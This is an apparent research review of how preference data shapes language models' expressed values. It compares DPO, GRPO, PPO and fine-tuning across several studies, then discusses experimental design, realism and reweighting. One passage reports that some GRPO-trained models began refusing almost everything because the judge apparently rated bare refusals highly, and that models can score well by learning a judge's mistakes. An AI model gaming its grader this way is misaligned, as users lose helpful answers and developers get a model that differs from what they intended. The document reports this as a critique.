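An audit can confirm that responses differ in the value, but developers pay for labels to change a model. Three experiments have tested how differences between responses, and disagreements about which is better, affect what a model learns. In each, the preferences came from a language model, a fixed rule or a survey rather than from people choosing between responses, so the researchers knew what the trained model should have learned.

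### The same prompts with different candidates

Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They made three versions of the dataset with different candidate responses:

- The one-model version has four responses that Llama-3.3-70B wrote independently of one another.
- The 21-model version has PRISM's original responses, also independent.
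- The diverse version has four responses that Llama-3.3-70B wrote together when asked for diverse values.

For each pole of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes, a GPT-4o judge compared the responses in each set. The response that best expressed the target value became the chosen one, and the other three became the rejected ones.

They then tried to teach these preferences to two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. The simplest, prompt-steering, leaves the model unchanged and adds ten prompts and their chosen responses to its instructions. The other three were supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, fine-tuning followed by DPO, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO. The judge compared each adapted model's answers to the test prompts with the original model's. A win rate of 0.5 means the two did equally well.

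The table gives the results for the smaller model. Each cell lists the one-model, 21-model and diverse versions in that order.

| Target value | Prompt-steering | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then DPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.490 / 0.511 / 0.525 | 0.495 / 0.563 / 0.696 | 0.489 / 0.563 / 0.812 | 0.512 / 0.583 / 0.827 |
| Secular-rational | 0.503 / 0.502 / 0.538 | 0.513 / 0.499 / 0.570 | 0.528 / 0.527 / 0.701 | 0.519 / 0.499 / 0.644 |
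| Survival | 0.401 / 0.494 / 0.428 | 0.469 / 0.614 / 0.739 | 0.509 / 0.616 / 0.808 | 0.492 / 0.650 / 0.796 |
| Self-expression | 0.609 / 0.545 / 0.770 | 0.568 / 0.523 / 0.771 | 0.676 / 0.632 / 0.958 | 0.570 / 0.538 / 0.877 |

Across both models, the diverse version had the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. Drawing from 21 models helped a little with traditional and survival values, but much less than asking one model for variety.

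The standard errors allow an estimate of how many comparisons were ties, which the win rates alone do not. For traditional values with DPO, the one-model version has a standard error of 0.005. If every comparison had a winner, 608 test prompts would give a standard error of about 0.020. Assuming one comparison per prompt and half a point for a tie, about 94% of the comparisons must have been ties, so training had hardly changed how traditional the answers were. For the diverse version, the same calculation gives about 63% wins, 37% ties and almost no losses.

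Some of the gains were small. Zhang and colleagues summarise the fine-tuned models' win rates with the diverse version as around 70–90%, but six of the 24 are clearly lower, and five of those six are for secular-rational values. The 70B model's three win rates for secular-rational values were only 0.546 to 0.640. One reason may be that the original model is already secular, which leaves little room for improvement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original model also leans towards self-expression, yet the 8B model reached a win rate of 0.958 for those values.

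The diverse version came first in every combination except prompt-steering the 8B model towards survival values. There its win rate was 0.428, against 0.494 for the 21-model version, so the steered model expressed survival values less than the original did. The one-model version's win rate of 0.401 towards survival is equivalent to 0.599 towards self-expression, nearly the same as the 0.609 it got when steering towards self-expression. This suggests that the steering prompt pushed the model towards self-expression whichever way the examples pointed, perhaps because it told the model to personalise its replies.

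Subtracting this side effect gives a fairer comparison. With the diverse version, the self-expression win rate was 0.770 when the examples favoured self-expression and 0.572 when they favoured survival, a difference of 0.198. The difference was 0.039 with the 21-model version and 0.010 with the one-model version. The diverse examples carried more information about the value than the others, even though the steering as a whole failed.

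### Two reasons for caution about the win rates

The same judge chose the preferred responses and graded the trained models. Zhang and colleagues argue that this keeps the comparison between datasets fair even if the judge makes mistakes. They are right if the question is whether a preference can be learned at all, but a model could also get a high win rate by learning the judge's mistakes.

Something like this happened during GRPO. When the target was traditional or survival values and the candidates came from ordinary sampling, some models began to refuse requests, and some trained on the 21-model version answered "no" to almost everything. GRPO reinforces responses that score well, so the judge was presumably rating bare refusals as more traditional than helpful answers, a rating few people would agree with.

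Generating all the responses in one call may also create differences between them that have nothing to do with the value. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on harmful preferences, generated its harmful and sound responses in separate passes for this reason. A model that writes both together may make them contrast in style, and a reward model could then learn the style instead of the content. The diverse version could have the same problem. A builder could test for it by generating a second diverse version with one call per response and checking whether models trained on it still differ in the same way from models trained on the original.

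The GRPO results have a further weakness. To stop models collapsing into refusals, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the penalty for moving away from the starting model separately for each combination. It was often 0.4 for ordinary samples and 0.1 or less for the diverse version, so the diverse version's models had more freedom to change. In four combinations, however, the one-model and diverse versions had equal penalties:

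| Model and target value | Penalty | One-model | Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, traditional | 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.827 |
| 70B, traditional | 0.05 | 0.616 | 0.794 |
| 70B, self-expression | 0.4 | 0.433 | 0.637 |
| 70B, secular-rational | 0.4 | 0.486 | 0.546 |

The diverse version still did better in all four, so the penalties don't explain its advantage there, though they may have inflated it elsewhere. The DPO results are safer to rely on because DPO used the same setting throughout, except in the 70B model's self-expression run.

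### Why similar responses teach so little

DPO raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for a frozen copy of it from before DPO began, A for the chosen response and B for the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

−log sigmoid(β·h), where h = log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)).

Here h measures how far training has shifted the model towards A and away from B, and β is a setting that the developer picks. Each training step moves the model in the direction

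β × sigmoid(−β·h) × (∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B)),

where ∇log π(A) is the change to the model's parameters that would most increase the probability of A. If A and B are both secular, a change that makes secular replies likelier raises both probabilities, and the subtraction largely cancels it. What remains are the ways in which A and B differ, such as length or tone. A reward model's training involves the same subtraction, so PPO, which relies on a reward model, inherits the problem.

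Supervised fine-tuning fails for a different reason. It trains the model only on the chosen response from each set, so it needs traditional replies among the candidates but doesn't need a contrast within each set. If only 15% of sets contain a traditional reply, as in the earlier test on everyday prompts, at least 85% of the replies used for training will not be traditional, however strongly the annotator prefers tradition.

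Existing datasets seem to have this problem. Bhatia and colleagues searched UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF for items resembling their own value-laden questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each response supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, then measured the distance between the probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. The distance was very small for most pairs, and the responses differed mainly in wordiness, tone and writing style. Movva and colleagues found much the same for PRISM with a different method.

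Bhatia and colleagues then trained models on both datasets and report that the models' stances hardly changed. To find out whether the data or the training methods were responsible, they built a dataset with a large gap in stance between the chosen and rejected replies. They took 9,453 prompts on 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had Qwen2.5-72B write two replies to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supporting reply was always chosen, and in the other the opposing reply was.

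The next table shows how training on each kind of data changed the average probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answer supports the position. The UltraFeedback figures come first, followed by those for the new pairs with the supporting reply chosen. The paper doesn't name the model behind the UltraFeedback figures, but it is presumably the same one. SimPO, or simple preference optimization, is a variant of DPO that drops the frozen copy and trains toward a fixed margin between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token.

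| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05, then −0.01 | +0.07, then +0.84 | +0.11, then +0.43 |
| Immigration | +0.11, then 0.00 | +0.02, then +0.53 | +0.18, then +0.15 |
| Climate action | +0.20, then +0.05 | +0.01, then +0.44 | +0.27, then +0.24 |

The contrast between UltraFeedback and the pairs designed to move the model is very clear for DPO, but mostly not for SimPO and PPO. SimPO moved the model about as far on immigration and climate with UltraFeedback as with the designed pairs, and PPO moved it further with UltraFeedback on all three topics. It is also hard to call a rise of 0.27 minimal.

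Refusals may explain the shifts after training on UltraFeedback. The model had already learned from WildChat, where many of the neutral answers are refusals. Training that favours helpful answers would make it refuse less, and its answers on these topics would then often count as supportive. If so, a model's stance can change because of a feature that has little to do with it, and a builder can't assume that a dataset without value gaps will leave the model's values unchanged.

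### How far each training method moves a model

Bhatia and colleagues publish results for each of the 11 topics, and the table averages the change in the probability of the stance that the data favoured. Before preference training, each model had supervised fine-tuning on either WildChat or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that an earlier OpenAI model generated.

| Starting model | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
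|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3B, after WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 4B, after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 4B, after WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3B or Qwen 4B, after Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3B or Qwen 4B, after Alpaca | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The last two rows list two models because the paper reports identical changes for both, to two decimal places on every topic. One set was almost certainly copied by mistake.

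Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the stances a model already has, that DPO amplifies them and only partly reverses them, and that SimPO has modest effects. The averages only partly support this. Qwen's results fit the claim about DPO, but DPO moved Llama at least as far towards opposition as towards support. PPO had almost no effect after WildChat, but after Alpaca it shifted the model further towards opposition than DPO did.

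Learning rate also seriously confounds the comparison between methods. DPO ran at 0.00001, while PPO and SimPO ran at 0.0000005, so DPO's nominal step size was 20 times as large. Earlier work recommended these settings for each method, so a developer who follows the usual advice may well see similar results. The researchers attribute SimPO's caution to its formula, but these results don't show that. Varying the size of SimPO's margin had little effect, which leaves the learning rate as a possible cause.

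Part of DPO's effect may also come from learning to state an opinion. The instructions for writing the replies required the model to reflect its value clearly in every response, and one supporting reply about reproductive rights refers to "Pro-choice advocates, like myself". On immigration, DPO reduced Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 0.51 when the data favoured support and by 0.40 when it favoured opposition. Training on outspoken replies might lower that probability whichever side they take. Including a balanced reply in some of the pairs would help distinguish learning to favour one side from learning to state an opinion at all.

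### The starting model and the setting β

DPO measures every change from a frozen copy of the starting model, so where a model ends up depends on where it started. Suppose a model gives a traditional reply 4% of the time, and training multiplies the odds of a traditional over a secular reply by 20. The odds rise from about 0.04 to 0.83, so the model gives a traditional reply 45% of the time. A model that started at 50% would reach 95% with the same training. This probably explains the partial reversals that Bhatia and colleagues describe.

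They offer a different reason, that the training signal is strongest when the starting model already assigns the chosen response a high probability. The formula doesn't support this, because the factor sigmoid(−β·h) depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, not on how likely the response was to begin with. The factor is therefore one half for every pair at the start of training.

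Their account of β also runs the wrong way. They write that smaller values of β hold the model closer to the starting point and that larger values allow stronger changes. To see what the objective implies, suppose that a share p of the labels favour A over B. The loss is lowest when sigmoid(β·h) equals p, which gives

final odds of A over B = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

If 70% of the labels favour A and the starting odds are even, the trained model chooses A 70% of the time at a β of 1 and 84% of the time at a β of 0.5. At a β of 0.1, the odds of it choosing A are nearly 4,800 to 1. Smaller values therefore let the model move further from where it started. Consistent with this, when Zhang and colleagues trained their 70B model on self-expression at a β of 0.05, it collapsed into counting "1, 2, 3" or repeating itself, and they fixed it by raising β to 0.2.

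Bhatia and colleagues report that their tests confirm their account. A short run could produce that result, because the size of the first steps is proportional to β, while the formula describes only where training would eventually settle. Their data also always favoured the same side, so p was 1 and the formula gives no stopping point. A developer who wants to limit how far DPO moves a model should still start by raising β, and then measure the result.

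### Why GRPO needs variety in the model's own answers

GRPO learns from a group of the model's own answers to each prompt, not directly from the candidate responses. Each answer's influence on training is

(its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores.

If all the answers to a prompt score alike, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Zhang and colleagues used four answers per prompt and scored each by having the judge compare it with a randomly chosen candidate from the dataset. Four secular answers would score alike whether the candidate was secular, in which case they would all tie, or traditional, in which case they would all lose. Putting a traditional reply in the dataset therefore isn't enough by itself for the model to learn from the prompt.

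The fine-tuning before GRPO probably made the difference. Suppose a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time. All four answers will then be secular for 85% of prompts, and it will learn almost nothing about tradition from those prompts. If fine-tuning on diverse responses first raises the figure to 40%, all four answers will be of one kind for only about 16% of prompts. The win rates for traditional values with the 8B model are consistent with this: GRPO raised the win rate from 0.696 to 0.827 after fine-tuning on the diverse version, but only from 0.495 to 0.512 after fine-tuning on the one-model version.

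PPO also learns from the model's own answers, which may be why it had so little effect after training on WildChat. A model that mostly refuses or stays neutral rarely produces an opposing answer for the reward model to reward. Training on Alpaca led models to take sides more often, so PPO had more answers that took a side to reinforce.

### When the labels disagree

In the two experiments so far, every label in a given run favoured the same value. Real annotators disagree. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the training data contains two groups' opinions in different proportions.

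They used multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and kept those on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They used half the questions for training, each reworded in 25 ways, and the other half only for testing. They made 11 versions of the training data, in which the share of examples where the first group's answer counted as correct ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

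This design varies the mixture of labels and keeps the responses fixed. Every DPO pair contains both groups' answers, so the value gap is always present. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns when the candidates differ, but not whether they need to differ.

Liu and colleagues trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways, all starting with supervised fine-tuning. They then counted how often each trained model's answers matched each group's. They call it amplification when a model favours the larger group by more than the training data does. If 70% of the labels come from Democrats and 85% of the model's answers are the Democratic one, the amplification is 15 percentage points. The table averages their results over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%.

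| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

A model that always gave the larger group's answer would score 25, and fine-tuning and DPO moved models more than halfway to that score. Amplification on the covered questions appeared in 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and groups.

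Some of this amplification arises because Liu and colleagues took the model's most probable option as its answer. A model that had learned a 70–30 split perfectly would give the larger group's answer a probability of 70% on every question, so it would appear to side with that group every time. When they used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on all five paths, most for fine-tuning alone, but didn't disappear.

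For DPO, the formula above predicts amplification whenever β is below 1. Liu and colleagues used 0.1, which would eventually turn a 70% majority into near-certainty. GRPO should in principle amplify too, since always giving the larger group's answer earns the most reward. It probably amplified less because training stalled. GRPO came after DPO, when the model was already very confident, so its eight sampled answers to a question would often have been identical. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation, and their confidence measurements fit it, but they didn't test it directly.

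On questions about subjects they hadn't seen, the models' answers still shifted with the mixture, but less. They changed mainly as the first group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and changed little more as it rose to 100%. Having the models write out their reasoning before answering removed most of the amplification on covered questions, so that agreement rose roughly in line with the mixture.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to undo a preference. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, so that the copies ranged from never agreeing with Democrats to agreeing 99% of the time. They then trained each copy again:

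- A second round of fine-tuning brought every copy back to an even balance when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic.
- DPO on evenly split data left the copies close to where they had started. Extreme copies needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers.
- Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the least reliable. With DPO followed by GRPO, four of the 11 copies never reached an even balance on any mixture. The same was true of five copies of Qwen and eight of OLMo, the other two models.

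The formula explains the DPO result. When half the labels favour each answer, p / (1 − p) is 1, so the final odds equal the starting odds. Fine-tuning instead fits the proportions in the new data, whatever odds the model started with. GRPO works poorly with extreme copies for the reason given earlier. If a model gives one group's answer 99% of the time, eight sampled answers will all agree 92% of the time.

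A religious-secular dataset with a well-designed value gap can therefore still leave a model as secular as before, or make it much more religious than its annotators. If the pooled annotations split evenly, DPO gives the model no net push away from its secular default. If 60% favour the religious reply, DPO with a β of 0.1 would eventually multiply the odds of a religious reply by 58. Neither outcome reflects a population in which 50% or 40% of people prefer the other reply, which is a strong reason to keep the annotators' identifiers and train separate or personalised models. However, the survey questions had short fixed answers, and a model that writes free text has more ways to compromise.

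### What remains untested with human labels

None of the three experiments trained a model on people's choices between responses. The first used a GPT-4o judge that applied one definition to every pair, the second used a fixed rule, and the third used a group's most common survey answer. Human annotators also care about accuracy, clarity and length, and may ignore the value on many prompts. The gains from diverse candidates will therefore probably be smaller with human labels, but nobody knows by how much. The country-specific models in *PLURAL* can't be used to estimate the difference either, because a language model inferred those preferences from survey answers.

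Community Alignment has human labels and diverse candidates but no matching set of ordinary candidates. Comparing it with PRISM wouldn't make up for this, because a difference between models trained on the two datasets could come from the prompts, the languages, the annotators or the type of label. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), which studies reward models using both datasets, notes that PRISM's annotators rated every response from 1 to 100, whereas Community Alignment's only picked a favourite out of four. PRISM's ratings can therefore provide a preference between any two responses and a measure of its strength.

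A direct test would be affordable. A researcher could recruit people who lean the same way, such as regular churchgoers, and randomly assign each of them to choose between either ordinary or diverse candidates for the same prompts. Collecting one choice per version for each of the 5,463 training prompts would take about 11,000 choices, less than 5% of the number in Community Alignment. The researcher would then train a copy of the same model on each version, and other churchgoers would blindly compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. The researcher would need about 370 of these comparisons per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 55% and 65%.

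## Trading control against realism

Tighter control over a preference dataset often reduces its ecological validity, which is how closely its prompts, responses and choices resemble those of real use. For example, a builder who has followed the steps so far has prompts on which religion matters, and pairs of religious and secular replies, matched in length and quality, that few users would ever see together.

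### Brunswik's representative design

Psychologists debated this trade-off long before anyone collected preference data for chatbots. In systematic design, the standard experimental method, researchers vary one or a few factors, hold the rest constant and observe the effect. Egon Brunswik, who died in 1955, spent much of his career opposing this method. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) explains his objections and reviews the evidence for them.

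Brunswik pointed out that holding things constant can make two variables correlate. In a classic experiment on judging size, all the objects stand at the same distance, so a larger object always casts a larger image on the retina. The experimenter can't tell whether people respond to the size of the object or the size of the image. Factorial designs have the opposite fault. They use every combination of the variables equally often, which removes correlations that exist in everyday life and can produce combinations that never occur there.

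A preference dataset can be both confounded and unrealistic. If every reply is three sentences long, a religious reply may have to drop some practical advice to make room for prayer, which makes religion correlate with unhelpfulness. Crossing religion with parental authority, as suggested earlier, separates two values that often go together, but it may produce some replies that no adviser would give.

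Brunswik's alternative was representative design, in which researchers sample situations from everyday life as carefully as they sample people. In his 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student for four weeks and interrupted her 180 times, at random intervals, to ask her to estimate the size of an object she was looking at. Hoffrage and Hertwig quote Brunswik's admission that the sample may "not be perfectly representative of 'life'", though he thought it more representative than any laboratory design could be. He used statistics to separate the variables afterwards.

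(Brunswik used "ecological validity" for something else, the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. Dhami and colleagues regret the modern usage, but it is now common.)

Evidence that the choice of design changes the results is mixed. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared people's judgements of realistic and artificial cases, and six of them reported differences. In one study, 18 San Diego judges set bail in invented cases that combined four pieces of information, and three of the four affected the amount. When researchers observed five of the judges setting bail in 105 real cases, only one piece of information did. The invented cases may have drawn attention to information that the judges usually ignore. But pieces of information that occur together in real cases are hard to separate statistically, so the analysis of the real hearings could have missed an influence.

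Research on overconfidence gives clearer evidence. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer. On a selected set of questions, people were right 52.9% of the time, with average confidence of 66.7%. On questions about randomly drawn German cities, they were right 71.7% of the time, with average confidence of 70.8%. A later review of 130 datasets found the same pattern on average. The selected questions seem to have included too many on which a sensible guess was wrong, so people looked like worse judges of their own knowledge than they are. Selecting prompts on which values conflict could similarly make people look more divided than they are.

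Brunswik also used hybrid designs. To study how people judge faces, he and a colleague combined facial features systematically and left out the faces that looked unrealistic. Later researchers seldom removed unrealistic cases. Of the 76 studies in Dhami and colleagues' review that built cases from a factorial design, only two did so. A dataset builder can screen replies with little effort by asking a few readers which ones they could imagine getting from a chatbot.

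### How controlled datasets differ from use

The five-country survey and Community Alignment illustrate these differences, partly because Zhang and colleagues publish their instructions and discuss their work's limitations.

The researchers wrote all 60 survey prompts. Someone with no niece has little at stake in which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece, and may just pick the reply that reads best. Community Alignment reduces this problem because annotators write every prompt after the first, which is fixed. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in 26 conversations, so roughly three in five comparisons followed a prompt the annotator wrote, though these follow-ups stay on a subject that someone else chose.

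The survey replies were only two or three sentences long, so a single sentence about duty or faith made up a large part of what people read. Such a sentence would probably matter less in an answer of several paragraphs. Length also complicates the comparison between people and models, because the judge compared the models' open-ended answers with a short balanced reply. A longer answer can include more options, which the judge may have counted as support for individual choice.

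The researchers also favoured clearly distinct replies, so the dataset is likely to exaggerate how much the value matters. In the linear model with w = 1, replies a full gap apart split annotators 73 to 27, while replies a fifth as far apart split them 55 to 45. If models in use differ only by the smaller amount, the value will matter less than the dataset suggests. The opposite error is also possible, because someone who would welcome a brief mention of prayer may reject a reply about nothing else, and so look secular. Adding some mildly religious replies would help detect both errors.

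Community Alignment's fixed prompts exclude politics and health, a ban that might well cover even Zhang and colleagues' example, "I'm struggling with a loss". Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, and their instructions suggested religion, family and politics, but each person then judged different replies. The dataset is therefore weakest for comparing people on some of the subjects that divide them most. The same instructions make values more common in the annotators' own prompts than in ordinary use. PRISM's unguided conversations reduce this problem.

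Annotators may also notice what the researchers are testing. In Community Alignment, the instructions were to rank responses by how well they fitted the annotator's "personal preferences, values, and interests", and the different outlooks of the four replies are a further hint. During the main collection, annotators had to justify 28% of their choices in writing, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations. This may lead annotators to choose replies they can defend over ones they like more.

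The format of a test can change models' behaviour too. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues, which showed that the values models express in survey-style tests often don't match those in their open-ended answers. A developer who trains a model on a preference dataset should therefore check the model's values in free text. The mismatch is also another reason for caution about the multiple-choice experiment with Pew survey questions.

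These differences weaken some conclusions more than others. Zhang and colleagues call their evidence against ordinary sampling a strong negative result, but say their evidence for asking for diverse values is weaker because it covers only the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. A similar argument applies to realism. If a model can't learn a preference when every label favours the same value, it is unlikely to learn it from real users' mixed choices. Even if it does learn the preference from such consistent labels, it might still fail to learn it from real users.

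### Whether artificial choices match real ones

The closest test of whether artificial choices match real behaviour comes from political science, which has borrowed conjoint experiments from market research. Participants judge descriptions of people, policies or products whose attributes vary at random, and the researcher estimates how much each attribute affects their judgments.

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, studied secret ballots in which some Swiss municipalities decided, until 2003, whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and integration. Because the researchers knew what the leaflets contained, they could estimate how much each attribute affected the votes. Applicants from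 Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands.

In 2014, the researchers showed 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities invented applicants with the same attributes. They randomly assigned each person to one of five formats, and later repeated one format with university students and staff. The table compares the results with the real votes. The errors are the differences between the survey and the real votes in the estimated effects of the attributes, in percentage points. The correlation is between the actual applicants' rejection rates as predicted from the survey and as predicted from the real votes.

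| Format | Average error | Largest error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Two applicants side by side in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| Two applicants in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| One applicant in a table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
| One applicant in a paragraph, accept or reject | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |
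| University sample: two applicants in a table, choose one | 7 | 28 | 0.23 |

Making a task look like real life evidently doesn't ensure realistic answers. The format most like the real leaflets, a single applicant described in a paragraph, had the lowest correlation in the main sample and showed no statistically significant effect of origin, whereas the best format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslavian applicants almost exactly. Hainmueller and colleagues think that comparing two applicants made people pay more attention. As evidence, they report that 72% of people who saw single paragraphs accepted every applicant, compared with 56% of those who saw pairs in a table. Some of that difference is probably because people who saw pairs judged 20 applicants instead of 10, so they had more chances to reject one.

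The results are fairly encouraging for preference datasets built on side-by-side comparison, but less so for requiring people to pick one of two options. Forced choice overestimated the advantage of long residence by as much as 21 points, though it captured the effect of origin well. Extending the follow-up question suggested earlier, so that annotators say whether each reply would be acceptable, would bring the task closer to the best Swiss format.

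The poor match in the university sample suggests that the choice of annotators can matter more than the format. Dataset builders should therefore recruit annotators who resemble the intended users, even if that means collecting fewer comparisons.

None of the formats predicted the overall level of rejection well. The best one implied that 21% of the actual applicants would be rejected, but 37% were. By analogy, a dataset may be less reliable for estimating what share of users want religious replies than for judging whether religion matters more than brevity.

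It is unclear how far these findings apply to chatbots. A survey can exactly copy the few facts in a short leaflet, but an annotator doesn't share the history and purpose behind a conversation. A company could run a similar test by using people's labelled choices to predict which replies they will accept, rewrite or abandon in their own chats.

### Matching the mix of prompts in use

Even if every choice is realistic, the dataset can contain the wrong mix of prompts. Conjoint experiments have the same problem with the descriptions they show. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai) reviewed political science articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% made every value of each attribute equally likely.

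De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed one such experiment, in which 1,583 people each chose between candidates in ten invented pairs. Two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights, compared with only three of 296 real Republican legislators. In the original analysis, being a woman made almost no difference to a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen (−0.09 percentage points). When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the candidates to resemble real legislators, being a woman was a disadvantage for Republicans and an advantage for Democrats.

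The mix matters only if the effect differs between cases. Suppose that half the prompts in a dataset involve a conflict between religious and secular values, compared with 5% of prompts in use. Define the effect as the share of choices that go to the religious reply minus the share that go to the secular one. It is 0.30 on value-conflict prompts (a split of 65 to 35) and 0.02 on the others (51 to 49). Then:

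- average in the dataset = 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.16
- average in use = 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.034

The dataset average is nearly five times too high. The error is the difference between the two effects times the difference between the two shares, 0.28 × 0.45 = 0.126. The error would be zero if the effect were the same on both kinds of prompt, or if the dataset had the right mix.

To correct it, the builder gives each item a weight equal to its kind's share in use divided by its share in the dataset. Value-conflict prompts get 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1 and the others get 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. The weighted average is then 0.034, but it is less precise because the value-conflict items now count for very little. A formula that Leslie Kish published in 1965 gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would be as precise:

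(Σw)² / Σw².

With 10,000 items, half of each kind, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 18,100. The effective sample size is 10,000² / 18,100, or about 5,525. The standard error rises by about 35%, to 0.013, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.06. Correcting for a second, unrelated mismatch of the same size, such as one in reply length, would reduce the effective sample size to about 3,050.

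The builder also needs to know the mix of prompts in real use, and a small error can matter. If value conflicts make up 10% of real prompts instead of 5%, the average in use is 0.048. If the builder estimates the mix with a classifier, the estimate needs the same correction for mistakes as coverage does. The mix can also change. People who have learned that chatbots give secular answers may have stopped asking for religious advice, and might start again if the answers changed. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend trying several plausible mixes when none is clearly right.

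Reweighting is appropriate for estimating how much a value matters across all use, but less useful for deciding how a model should behave. A model that acted on the average of 0.034 would nearly ignore religion when someone asks for help with a eulogy, where the preference is strong. The developer needs the model to learn both effects and when each applies, and the many value-conflict prompts in the original dataset help with that.

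### Why natural data can also mislead

One response to all these problems is to collect choices between ordinary answers to real requests, instead of using artificial prompts and replies. Such data would represent current use well but might contain almost no information about the value.

Earlier calculations suggested that an ordinary reply has about a 4% chance of being traditional, so two independent replies to the same prompt would differ on tradition about 7.7% of the time (2 × 0.04 × 0.96). If 5% of prompts involve a value conflict and the same rate applies to them, about 38 of 10,000 natural comparisons would pair a traditional reply with a secular one on such a prompt. An effect of 0.30 estimated from those 38 would have a 95% interval from about zero to 0.60. Matching the 5,000 such comparisons in the controlled dataset would take about 1.3 million natural ones.

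Zhang and colleagues' experiments with PRISM's prompts also support this, since models learned much less from PRISM's original replies than from the diverse ones.

The few natural comparisons that contain a value gap may be unusual. Models probably give religious replies mostly to users who have already mentioned their faith. The people choosing between religious and secular replies would then be mainly religious, and the data would exaggerate how popular religious replies are. This is Brunswik's problem of tied variables, except that ordinary use, rather than an experimenter, ties the type of reply to the user's faith.

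Reweighting can make a controlled dataset resemble ordinary use if the dataset contains every kind of prompt that matters. But it can't recover preferences about replies that nobody saw, so a builder who has to choose between controlled data and data from ordinary use has good reason to start with controlled data. Reweighting also can't add missing subjects, such as health and politics, which Community Alignment's fixed prompts leave out.

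### Combining control with realism

A builder can often keep the value gap while making everything else more natural. De la Cuesta and colleagues call this mixed randomisation. The researcher varies the attribute of interest evenly and draws the others from their real-world distribution. They prove that this is the most efficient of their designs when only one attribute is of interest, assuming that the features of one option don't change the effect of the other's. For a dataset about religion, the builder would take real prompts and write a religious and a secular reply to each, using typical lengths and formats. Length would vary as it does in real use, but independently of religion.

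Four other remedies deal with different problems:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a group of natural prompts | Invented requests and missing subjects | Getting users' permission and removing personal details | Replies without a value gap |
| Including default responses | Not knowing whether people want a change at all | Fewer places for other replies | Unrealistic prompts |
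| Reweighting | The wrong mix of prompts | Precision | Missing prompts, exaggerated replies |
| Testing on untouched conversations | Not knowing how the trained model performs in use | A second round of human judgements | Gaps in data already collected |

The builder has to decide how many natural prompts to add. The next table assumes a budget of 10,000 comparisons, each between a religious and a secular reply, and uses the effects from the reweighting example. "Natural" means a random sample of real prompts, and "controlled" means a set in which half the prompts involve a value conflict.

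| Mix of prompts | Value-conflict prompts | Standard error of the effect on them | Effective sample for the average in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 controlled | 5,000 | 0.013 | 5,525 |
| 8,000 controlled, 2,000 natural | 4,100 | 0.015 | About 6,500 |
| 10,000 natural | 500 | 0.043 | 10,000 |

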